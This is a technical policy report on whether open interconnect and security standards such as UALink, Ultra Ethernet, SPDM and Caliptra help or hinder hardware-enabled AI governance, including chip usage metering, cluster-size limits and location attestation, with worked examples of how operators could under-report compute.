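# Do open hardware standards help or hinder hardware-enabled AI governance?

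## What are hardware-enabled governance and open hardware standards?

Hardware-enabled governance is a set of proposals for regulating artificial intelligence through the chips that run it. Regulators, auditors or treaty partners would rely on functions in a chip, or in the equipment beside it, to report how the chip is used or enforce rules about its use. Open hardware standards are published specifications that let products from different companies work together by defining, for example, the shape of a connector or the format of the messages it carries. These standards are relevant to hardware-enabled governance because AI chips work in groups of thousands, which companies connect and secure partly with proprietary technology and partly with shared specifications.

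### Why regulators look at chips

The chips at issue are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A seller or a government can withhold an accelerator because it is a physical object, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it around the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for governing AI through hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable, because they need buildings that draw a great deal of power, and quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

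Few firms make these chips. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML supplies crucial machinery. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. A rule aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips would also leave almost all other electronics unaffected, since these chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

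Outsiders can even count accelerators, though only roughly. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on one Nvidia model, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of that computing power to five US companies and just over 5 per cent to Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates these figures from company accounts and analysts' research because most sellers do not disclose exact sales. The figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI quotes an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. So an outsider can learn roughly how many accelerators exist and who bought most of them, but not where a particular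 chip ended up or what it is computing.

### Inside an AI data centre

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. H100s typically sit eight to a box, so that many would fill about 2,000 boxes. Inside each box, very fast links called the scale-up network join the eight accelerators so closely that they work almost as one machine. A group of accelerators joined this way is called a pod. A slower scale-out network connects the boxes into one large cluster. All these links, and the protocols that carry data over them, are called interconnect.

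Scale-up and scale-out networks differ in the distance they span. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes scale-up links as reaching up to about 10 metres, with a target delay of less than a millionth of a second, and the scale-out links it covers as 10 to 150 metres long. Pods are growing, however, and a pod may now fill one or more racks. Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* gives a maximum of 576 GPU packages for pods built with NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up technology.

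*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) uses a worked example to show why the faster network matters. Eight accelerators divide up the calculations within each layer of Llama 3.1 405B and must repeatedly merge their partial results. In a common arrangement, each of *n* accelerators sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the merged data. For a batch of 8,192 tokens (fragments of text), the merged data is about 268 megabytes, so each accelerator sends about 470 megabytes. To send that in two milliseconds, each needs a connection of about 235 gigabytes per second. A fast scale-out adapter carries 100 gigabytes per second per port, and several accelerators may have to share it. Engineers therefore try to keep this kind of traffic inside the pod and use the slower network for exchanges that can better tolerate delay.

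### Three mechanisms

O'Gara and colleagues use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" broadly, to cover functions in network cards and switches as well as in accelerators. Some versions would need only a software update to existing chips. Related mechanisms are already in everyday use. According to the think tank CNAS (2024), iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

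Most proposals share two components, a root of trust and attestation. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret key, and the chip's other security depends on it. Attestation is a statement from a device about its identity or state, signed with the chip's secret key. An outsider with the matching public key can confirm which device produced the statement and that nobody has altered it.

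Usage verification means checking claims about the computation that chips have performed. In the simplest version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip signs the reading. More ambitious versions would distinguish AI training from other work, or confirm that a developer had run a certain safety test, without showing the auditor the model. Domestic regulators could use verification to check what developers report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking developers' figures. Treaty partners would need more than a check on declared training runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns how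 a cluster's operator could prove to an auditor that no undeclared work ran on it at all, which is much harder than showing the size of one declared run.

A cluster-size limit is a technical cap on how many accelerators can efficiently train one model together. O'Gara and colleagues set out two designs. With a fixed pod, the manufacturer authorises a set of chips to exchange data at full speed with one another and only slowly with anything else. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and stops at a permitted number, which a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower. Under either design, the buyer could still run models and train small ones, but could not combine the chips for the largest training runs. This makes the limit attractive for exports to countries that a government only partly trusts. Ansari traces one version to a request for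 comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls. That version would have limited communication outside an authorised pod to below 1 gigabyte per second, a hundredth of the speed of the fast adapter in the example above. A domestic regulator or a treaty body could use the same cap to reserve the largest clusters for licensed developers.

Location attestation uses a chip's own key to provide evidence of roughly where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, and measurements from several servers narrow the area further. The main purpose is to help governments enforce export controls by checking whether chips allowed into one country have moved to another.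 O'Gara and colleagues also see benefits for owners and sellers. An owner could show cheaply that no chips have gone missing, and a government with good location evidence might have less reason to extend its controls to third countries. The same evidence could later support a treaty that reserves advanced chips for states that keep to agreed safety standards.

Ansari rates location checks that rely on software and timing as near-term engineering, on-chip computation counters as still needing research and development, and networking limits built into the chip as speculative.

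### Three senses of "open"

An open standard usually means a published specification that any company may implement on stated terms. A proprietary interface, such as Nvidia's NVLink, is instead a connection whose specification and licensing one company controls. But "open" has never had one agreed meaning. *Open Standards Requirements* (Krechmer, 2005) lists ten requirements behind the word and argues that standards writers, the companies that implement standards, and the customers who buy the products each care about a different subset.

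Discussions of hardware governance need to distinguish three senses of "open". The specification may be open, so that anyone can read it and build to it. The body that writes it may be open, so that any interested company can join and take part in decisions. Or the product's design may be open source, so that anyone can inspect, copy and change the circuits. None of these guarantees that the technology is free of charge. Under a joint definition by several standards organisations, published on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, an open standard is developed by a consensus process that excludes no affected party, and the public can obtain its text on reasonable terms. Patent holders may still charge for licences.

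RISC-V is a published specification that anyone may use without a fee. It defines an instruction set, which is the set of commands that software can give a processor. RISC-V International, a non-profit association, maintains the specification. A company that builds a RISC-V processor does not have to release its source code, which "can be completely closed".

PCI-SIG, the consortium of companies that writes the standard for the PCI Express connection inside most computers, comes closer to combining open membership with restricted specifications. It has more than 900 members and, according to the membership text on Design & Reuse, admits any company interested in working with the technology. Members can read the specifications online for free, but non-members have to buy them.

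NVIDIA has released an open-source design, NVDLA, but keeps control over it. NVDLA is a small accelerator for running AI models in devices, and NVIDIA offers it royalty-free under a licence that it wrote itself. Outsiders can study the hardware and submit changes. NVIDIA's *NVDLA Primer* calls the project an "open, directed community", which is quite different from a committee where rival chipmakers vote.

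Policymakers need different kinds of openness for different purposes. A legislator who wants the same feature in every manufacturer's chips needs a common specification, and has to deal with the companies that write it. A government that must rely on a foreign rival's chips wants to see how the mechanism works inside, which a published message format would not show. For this reason, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), a proposal for verifying treaties through functions added to accelerators, calls for mechanisms that are fully open source and auditable.

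### What a standard fixes and what it leaves to the maker

An interface standard specifies a product's connectors, the messages it sends and accepts, and how it responds to messages it receives, so that other products can work with it. The maker decides the rest. For example, a standard could define the format in which an accelerator attests to its location. Unless the standard also set a level of protection for the secret key used in the attestation, two chips could both comply even if one maker protected its key well and the other badly.

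Even the text of a standard can leave some features optional. Ultra Ethernet is a published standard aimed mainly at scale-out networks. According to Hoefler and colleagues, who wrote the specification, it requires only two established functions of a network switch: spreading traffic over equally good paths and marking data packets when a queue builds up. Another function, which helps the receiver notice lost data quickly, is optional. For some tasks, the specification suggests several methods and allows companies to invent their own. It also groups features for the devices at each end of a connection into three profiles of differing complexity, and two devices can use the richest profile they both support.

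Companies like this flexibility because it lets them compete while keeping their products compatible, but it is a weakness for a governance mechanism. If a usage meter were an optional feature of a standard, a manufacturer could leave it out and still sell a fully compliant product. If two devices could agree to work without a feature that one of them lacked, both would be limited to what the older or simpler device supported.

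Conformance testing checks whether a product does what the standard requires. Krechmer lists objective tests among the ten requirements of openness, though most standards bodies did not yet support that requirement in 2005. Today PCI-SIG helps its members test whether their products comply with the standard and work together. RISC-V International relies on its trademark. Members may use the name for compliant products, but a processor that departs from the framework may not be called RISC-V. The rule does not stop a company from building such a processor and selling it under another name. To keep a non-conforming product off the market, a government would have to write the standard into law or into the conditions of an export licence.

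Ordinary conformance tests are also designed for cases where the maker and buyer both want the product to work as specified. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with hardware-enabled mechanisms, the chip's owner may be the attacker. A chip could pass every test of its messages at the factory and still fail to withstand an attack by an owner with time, money and physical possession of the chip.

Whether open standards help or hinder therefore depends on whether openness makes a mechanism easier to require and whether it makes the mechanism easier to avoid. The answers may differ from one mechanism to the next. A shared specification gives lawmakers a single text that binds many manufacturers, but those manufacturers help to write it and can vote to make the feature optional. A government may find it easier to instruct one dominant company. A published interface also allows anyone to build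 compatible equipment, including equipment that leaves the mechanism out.

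## Which standards connect and secure AI chips, and who controls them?

A government that wants a new feature in the links between accelerators has to deal with whoever writes the specification for those links. Nvidia alone writes the specification for NVLink, its scale-up technology. Two consortia, UALink and Ultra Ethernet, write the main open alternatives. Their members include Nvidia's competitors, some of its largest customers and, in Ultra Ethernet's case, Nvidia itself.

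### NVLink, UALink and Ethernet inside the pod

Outsiders have no formal say in changes to NVLink, but Nvidia no longer reserves the technology for its own accelerators. Martin (2026), in *Cornelis Mounts Scale-Up Challenge To Nvidia, Teases Potential Qualcomm Tie-Up*, reports that Nvidia has spent more than a year promoting NVLink to competitors that build rack-sized systems around their own chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Arm and Qualcomm have signed up to support it. Nvidia thereby earns revenue from systems that might otherwise have cost it sales. If Nvidia added a governance mechanism to NVLink, the mechanism might also end up in pods built around rivals' accelerators, depending on what the rivals' licences require.

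Several of Nvidia's competitors and customers formed a group in May 2024 to define an alternative to NVLink. The group incorporated later that year as the UALink Consortium, with board members from AMD, AWS, Astera Labs, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. It ratified version 1.0 of its specification on 8 April 2025 (UALink Consortium, 2025). The specification allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod, compared with 576 for NVLink.

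UALink lets accelerators read and write one another's memory directly, and its designers kept it simple for that purpose. NAND Research's *UALink Consortium Releases UALink 1.0* projects that its switch chips will be a half to a third the size of equivalent Ethernet chips, with power savings of 150 to 200 watts per accelerator. The firm expected the first products 12 to 18 months after the specification, roughly April to October 2026.

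Ethernet, the usual networking technology in data centres, is another way to connect chips within a pod. Broadcom has its own version for this, Scale Up Ethernet. A wider group of companies is developing ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) through the Open Compute Project (OCP), where companies share designs for data-centre hardware. In October 2026 the switch maker Arista announced Ethernet designs for both scale-up and scale-out networks, with AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm among its partners. The scale-up designs use ESUN, according to *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026).

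Many companies back more than one of these technologies. AWS helped found UALink and also supports NVLink. Qualcomm has signed up for NVLink, works with Arista on Ethernet and may work with Cornelis, a start-up that plans to support both UALink and ESUN. A consortium's membership list is therefore a poor predictor of what its members will build.

### Marvell drops native UALink switches

In December 2026 Marvell, a networking chip designer and one of UALink's suppliers, abandoned its native UALink switches, according to *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026). The company will focus instead on UALink-over-Ethernet and other Ethernet-based products for scale-up networks. Its chief executive cited the industry saying "Ethernet always wins" when explaining the decision on an earnings call.

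Marvell had not always thought Ethernet was the better technology for the job. In a discussion earlier in 2026, its executive Dave Lazovsky described UALink's direct memory operations as inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets. In 张's *AI基础设施撞上"墙"*, a Chinese-language report of the discussion, Lazovsky also estimates that about four companies account for more than 75 per cent of the potential market for data-centre infrastructure. With so few large buyers, a technically better switch can fail because one or two of them choose something else. That may have happened here, though this is an inference from the small number of buyers and not Marvell's stated reason.

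The decision suggests that Ethernet switches will outlast native UALink ones. UALink could survive in a reduced role, since UALink-over-Ethernet keeps its memory operations and uses Ethernet to carry them. One supplier's withdrawal is also not conclusive, because AMD, Google and Microsoft back the standard. But a governance feature built into UALink's switches would now reach fewer products than expected, so it would be better to put it in the accelerators at each end of the connection.

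Putting the feature into Ethernet switches would have the opposite problem, because Ethernet also serves offices, telephone networks and data centres that do no AI work. A rule for all Ethernet equipment would lose the narrow targeting that makes accelerators attractive to regulators, so regulators would have to limit the rule to the versions made for pods.

### Ultra Ethernet and the scale-out network

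Nvidia is also a major supplier of scale-out networks. It sells InfiniBand, a specialised technology for supercomputers, and Spectrum-X, its own line of Ethernet equipment. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* reports that Spectrum-X was outselling InfiniBand by a large margin in the generation of systems built around Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. It also reports that standard Ethernet was far behind in performance unless a company put significant effort into proprietary improvements.

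Ultra Ethernet is an attempt to share such improvements through an open standard. Its consortium formed in 2023 and published version 1.0 of the specification in June 2025. The specification covers how machines send data across the network, how they avoid congestion, and how one machine reads or writes another's memory without interrupting its processor (remote direct memory access, or RDMA). The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Accelerating AI with Open Standards* describes a design meant to support up to a million machines working on a single job, not to cap cluster size.

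Version 1.1 followed on 12 October 2026 and extends the specification to scale-up networks, which connect accelerators within a pod (Kerner, 2026, *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*). The main obstacle was that these accelerators exchange many short messages, which make packet overhead proportionally larger. A basic Ultra Ethernet packet carries 104 bytes of addressing and control information, which adds 2.5 per cent to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data but about 40 per cent to one with 256 bytes. Version 1.1 therefore adds a simpler profile for short-range links and an optional, smaller header.

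The new version also allows switches to do some of the arithmetic. In the training example from the previous section, each accelerator sends almost twice the size of the merged data because the accelerators merge it among themselves. If a switch merges the data, each accelerator sends its data only once. *Ultra Ethernet становится технологией серверных межсоединений* (2026), an article from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы, gives the consortium's estimate that each device would send one gigabyte instead of two for a one-gigabyte result. A rule that treated accelerators as the only place where computation happens would miss the work done in switches.

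Some of these functions could reach existing equipment through software updates, but the main ones need new hardware. In 2025 the consortium hoped to publish many of the additions in the first half of 2026, but publication took until October. A governance feature that needed new hardware would face similar delays, and data centres would then need time to replace their equipment.

A consortium's members do not have to use the standards it publishes. Meta helped found the Ultra Ethernet Consortium and supplied its first chairperson. In August 2026, *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring et al., 2026) presented a different method of sending data over Ethernet, which Meta had designed for its own AI clusters. Meta released the specification through OCP for anyone to adopt, along with reference software and compliance tests, according to ServerNews' *MetaRoCE* (2026). If a government persuaded the consortium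 to adopt a usage meter, a large buyer could build its next network on another open specification.

### The standards that secure the chips

A separate group of standards covers a device's identity and the secrecy of its data. Most of the mechanisms in the previous section would need something like these standards, although none of them governs how an owner uses an accelerator.

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets one component request an attestation of another's identity and software before trusting it. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, maintains it (DMTF, 2026).

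DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a method of deriving a device's keys each time the device starts. The device combines a secret unique to the chip with a measurement of the first software it will run, so altering that software changes the keys. The Trusted Computing Group, another industry consortium, maintains the specifications.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into accelerators and other data-centre processors. It uses DICE to derive its keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it through OCP, and the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open-source hardware, hosts the design. Caliptra is therefore more open than the interconnect standards.

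Three more specifications cover encryption of data travelling between chips. PCI-SIG maintains an option for PCI Express called Integrity and Data Encryption. The UALink consortium maintains UALink's security layer, UALinkSec, and the Ultra Ethernet consortium maintains an optional one in its transport protocol. All three protect an owner's data from someone who taps the link, so they would also prevent an inspector from reading the traffic without the owner's help.

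### How the two consortia make decisions

A charter and membership agreement set the rules for Ultra Ethernet under the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that provides a legal structure for standards projects. Steering members, the top tier, each appoint one person to the committee that runs the consortium. The first nine seats went to AMD, Arista, Atos, Broadcom, Cisco, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. New companies need the committee's approval to join. Steering members pay $50,000 a year, general members $20,000 and contributors $5,000, and all must also belong to the Linux Foundation.

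The steering committee and the working groups try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of at least three-quarters of the eligible companies. A company is eligible if it took part in at least half of the last four meetings, and it has one vote however many people it sends. With nine eligible companies, a proposal would need seven votes, so three companies could block it. General members can vote in working groups but not on the steering committee, and contributors can take part in discussions but cannot vote.

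A new specification has to pass the working group and then the steering committee, so opponents of a governance feature would have two opportunities to stop it. They could also settle for making it optional, which might be easier to agree on.

Ultra Ethernet's patent terms are "reasonable and non-discriminatory" (RAND). Members must offer a licence for any patent that a company cannot reasonably avoid when implementing the specification, including its optional features, and may charge royalties. The consortium's working groups could have chosen a royalty-free policy from the same set of standard forms, but none did.

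UALink's published membership documents are less informative. The UALink Consortium's *Participation Agreement* binds members to its bylaws and intellectual property policy, and to any later amendments. The rules on voting and patents are in those separate documents. Two levels of membership are open to applicants. Adopters pay $3,000 a year to see the finished specifications and build products from them. Contributors pay $15,000 a year and can also join the technical working groups and read drafts, according to the consortium's *Join Us* page. Both pay an additional fee in the first year.

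| | UALink | Ultra Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A board: AMD, AWS, Astera Labs, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft at incorporation; Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys joined later | A steering committee: AMD, Arista, Atos, Broadcom, Cisco, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft at the start |
| Voting | Separate bylaws set the rules | Consensus if possible, otherwise three-quarters of eligible companies, with one vote each |
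| Patents | A separate intellectual property policy sets the terms | Reasonable and non-discriminatory licences; royalties allowed |
| Conformance testing | Not among the listed benefits of membership | A working group writes tests for each profile |
| Chinese firms that have joined | Alibaba, at board level | Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, ByteDance, H3C, Huawei, Lenovo, Tencent and several smaller firms |
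| Work on usage reporting, cluster limits or location | None in its joint work list with DMTF | None in the scope of any working group |

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (UEC) was still preparing its conformance programme when it released version 1.0 of its specification. The Linux Foundation's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* referred to "upcoming compliance and interoperability programs", and version 1.1 clarified the testing requirements. The working group is meant to test each product against the profile its maker says it supports, so a governance feature included only in the profile with the most features would not be tested in products that support simpler profiles.

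### Chinese companies and government laboratories

Chinese companies belong to both consortia. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, H3C and Tencent joined the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in a group of 27 new members. In August 2024, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2024) announced 40 more, including Lenovo and several smaller Chinese firms, along with Nvidia. By April 2025 the consortium had more than 120 member companies, according to *UEC Overview* (Carlson, 2025).

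No Chinese company had one of Ultra Ethernet's first nine committee seats, but Alibaba joined UALink's board before version 1.0 came out (UALink Consortium, *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium (UALink) Welcomes Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys*). A US official who asked UALink for a cluster-size limit aimed at exports to China would be asking a board that includes one of the likely targets. Ultra Ethernet's charter requires members to obtain any export licence they need before sharing technology, but it does not put export controls into the products.

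The US government also has a link to Ultra Ethernet through three Department of Energy laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which joined in 2024. They are large buyers of supercomputers and have ordinary technical reasons to take part. Still, their membership lets people who work on government projects follow drafts that outsiders cannot, since members may not publish working-group material without permission.

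### No work on governance features

Neither consortium's available work plans include usage reporting, cluster-size limits or location attestation. The evidence is stronger for Ultra Ethernet, because its charter sets out the scope of eight working groups and none includes these mechanisms. The groups cover the physical layer, link layer, transport, software, storage, compliance, management, and performance and debugging. The consortium's plans after version 1.0 focused on congestion, short messages, scale-up networks and arithmetic in switches.

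The management group's scope includes monitoring the devices on a network and finding out what they are, how they connect and what they can do. Enforcing a cluster-size limit would require much of the same information. But the group is writing tools for the network's operator, the party that a regulator would want to check. An operator's map of its cluster is useful to an auditor only if the auditor can tell that it is complete.

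The most detailed evidence on UALink is a list of joint work agreed with DMTF (2026). The list covers changes to Redfish, DMTF's standard for managing servers remotely, so that operators can manage UALink equipment with familiar tools. It includes only joint work, so UALink's own working groups could be considering other features.

A more basic obstacle is that Ultra Ethernet's charter allows the consortium to write specifications "solely to enable products to interoperate", and every working group has to stay within that purpose. A common format for usage reports might qualify, because different companies' equipment would have to exchange and read them. A cap on the number of accelerators that can work together would be much harder to justify, since its purpose is to stop compatible products from connecting.

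## Can common standards help verify what AI chips are used for?

Existing security standards cover a chip's identity and its firmware (built-in software), but not how much computation it has done. A consortium such as Ultra Ethernet might be able to write a common format for usage reports that include this figure without changing its charter, but a chip could still report a false figure in that format.

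### How attestation works

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key, or a secret value from which the chip derives its keys, and certifies the matching public key. Nvidia fuses the keys of its H100 into the chip during manufacture, according to Ansari. O'Gara and colleagues prefer chips that generate their own keys, because then no copy of the secret ever exists outside the chip.

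Then, each time the chip starts, it hashes its firmware before running it. The hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the firmware. The chip stores the hash where later software cannot rewrite it.

To check the chip, a verifier sends it a challenge containing a random number that the verifier has never used before. The chip signs this number together with its measurements and returns the result. Because the number is new, the owner cannot replay a reply that the chip gave last month, when it was running different firmware. The verifier then checks the signature with the public key and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of firmware versions the verifier is willing to accept. The manufacturer usually supplies these reference values.

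The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a general architecture for this process in 2023 as RFC 9334. The security standards from the previous section fill in much of the detail.

| Step | What existing standards cover | What usage verification would also need |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sets a key | DICE defines how to derive keys, and Caliptra implements it | A list of every relevant chip's public key |
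| The chip measures its firmware | DICE and Caliptra | A meter that the owner cannot reset |
| The verifier sends a fresh challenge | SPDM | Nothing new |
| The chip signs a reply | SPDM, for identity, firmware and configuration | Agreed fields for operation counts, the period covered and cluster membership |
| The verifier checks the reply | RFC 9334 describes the role of reference values | A way to check a count and to combine reports from many chips |

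The operation count in the last row is the hardest to verify. A verifier knows the correct hash of an approved firmware version in advance, so it can recognise a wrong one. It has no such reference value for an operation count, because the count depends on what the owner did with the chip. The signature proves only that a particular chip sent the number. To believe the number, the verifier has to trust the meter, the firmware that reads it and everything between them.

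### What performance counters measure

The easiest source for a usage report is the performance counters already built into accelerators, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes how Nvidia uses two of these counters to monitor its own large clusters.

The main counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores were active. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. Because a chip's clock slows down when it gets hot or draws too much power, the researchers also adjust for clock speed:

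utilisation = share of cycles active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If a chip's tensor cores are active in 44 per cent of cycles and its clock runs at 90 per cent of maximum, the chip is running at about 40 per cent of its peak rate. An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 per cent it would perform roughly 3.9 × 10^14 per second.

That calculation assumes the chip was working with 16-bit numbers. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers at 1.98 × 10^15, twice the 16-bit rate. The activity counter gives the same reading in both cases. A report of tensor core activity would therefore leave the operation count uncertain by a factor of two unless it also included the number format.

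With that information, the counters are fairly accurate. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues' measure came within two percentage points of the true utilisation after they corrected for a known source of error. Across 608 real training jobs, it correlated at 0.78 with the figures the training software reported. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 per cent utilisation when the counters showed 26 per cent, because its formula did not fit the model's design. Even an honest developer can therefore give a regulator a figure that is wrong by a factor of two, and a hardware counter can expose the mistake.

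Performance counters are less reliable if the developer is dishonest, because users can control and reset them. O'Gara and colleagues call for "secure meters" that users cannot reset, along with a stored total that survives a loss of power. Flash memory is too slow and wears out too quickly for a chip to save every new operation count. The chip might instead save the total once an hour and use a small reserve of power to save it again if the electricity fails.

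Ansari compares adapted counters with two other metering designs. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and the other puts a separate processor in a protective enclosure. Adapted counters are the cheapest and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against an adversary. They suit domestic regulation, where data-centre operators mostly cooperate.

### A worked example with 1,024 chips

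Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,024 accelerators for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the H100's 16-bit rate, and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues give 35 to 50 per cent as the healthy range for training. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

1,024 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 operations

If the law requires developers to report any run above 10^24 operations, they must report this one. But if only half the chips send reports, the verifier sees about 5.3 × 10^23 operations, and the run appears to be well below the threshold. Leaving out only 60 of the 1,024 chips is enough to bring the reported total just under 10^24, because each chip contributes about 1.04 × 10^21 operations.

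Whether a single reporting format across vendors would prevent this depends on why the chips are missing. If half of them came from a manufacturer whose reports the verifier could not read, a common format would solve the problem. So would a program that translated each manufacturer's reports, which would not be a great burden because there are so few major manufacturers. Manufacturers may have more to gain from a common format than regulators do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of compliance requirements, although it also considers their adoption of any such mechanism the main obstacle.

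A common definition of an operation would be more valuable than a common file format. Tensor cores process matrices in blocks of fixed size, and software fills incomplete blocks with zeros, so the chip performs more operations than the mathematics requires. For large matrices whose dimensions fit the hardware well, Pedersen and colleagues found an average excess of 2 to 3 per cent and a maximum of about 9 per cent. If the excess in the example were 9 per cent, a manufacturer that counts every operation the chip performs would report 1.06 × 10^24, while one that counts only the necessary operations would report 0.97 × 10^24. Both manufacturers would be reporting honestly, but only the first would report a figure above the threshold.

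Other chips might be missing because they are too old to have a secure meter, or because the operator deliberately left them out. A common format solves neither problem. The verifier also needs an independent count of the chips and a rule for treating those that don't report.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a rule of this kind. A data centre would have to account for its chips' time and show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. The example cluster has 737,280 chip-hours in the month. If the operator's reports account for only half, the other 368,640 could have supplied another 5.3 × 10^23 operations at the same utilisation, so the operator has not shown that it stayed below the threshold.

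This works only for chips that the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are attributed either to China as a whole or to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. They would be enough for about 4,400 clusters the size of the one in the example.

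A more ambitious report could also list the other chips each chip had exchanged data with. If 512 chips reported and 512 did not, the missing chips would appear in the reporting chips' lists. However, producing these lists reliably requires something to monitor the links between chips.

### The guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to verify what an AI chip is used for by adding a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which this "guarantee processor" can read all the data and instructions that go in and out of the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it, so they can no longer sign reports. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip.

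The guarantee processor would combine detailed records from many chips into a simple statement, for example that a model's training used fewer than a given number of operations. The developer would not have to reveal the exact number or anything else about the model. Such a processor could be much smaller than the accelerator it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations to check the results. Checking one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip this way would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

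Operations in a cluster can be counted twice, because chips pass results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the second chip reports a running total of 3,000 and the first adds this to its own 2,000, the total becomes 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

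To avoid counting the same operations twice, each guarantee processor would keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that had contributed to its data. It would attach this log to everything it sent. A processor that received a log would add any new chips to its own log and, for chips already there, keep the higher of the two counts. In the example, both logs would end with 2,000 operations for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another.

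An operator could still split a long run into several short ones, disguising the results of each as ordinary data and feeding them into the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect outside data or that the system delay it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, they estimate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations.

This design needs a common format much more than simple usage reports do. A regulator can translate reports from different manufacturers afterwards, but guarantee processors would have to read and extend one another's logs during training, so every device in the cluster would have to use the same format. That includes any switch that adds up results from several accelerators, as Ultra Ethernet 1.1 allows, because Petrie and Aarne's scheme requires such a switch to become a flexHEG device too.

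### Why the interconnect protocol matters

Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor on the chip's main data path an "interlock". An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, but not the link, because its work on the link depends on the interconnect protocol. It has to identify where each message begins and ends, which device sent it and which part is data. It also has to attach the log without breaking the connection and, if the link is encrypted, hold the keys.

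An outside company could design an interlock for a published protocol such as UALink by studying the specification, but it would need Nvidia's help to design one for NVLink. Even with a published protocol, the accelerator's maker would still have to let the interlock take part in exchanging encryption keys. The interlock would also have to keep up with the link's speed. An H100 can move 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's.

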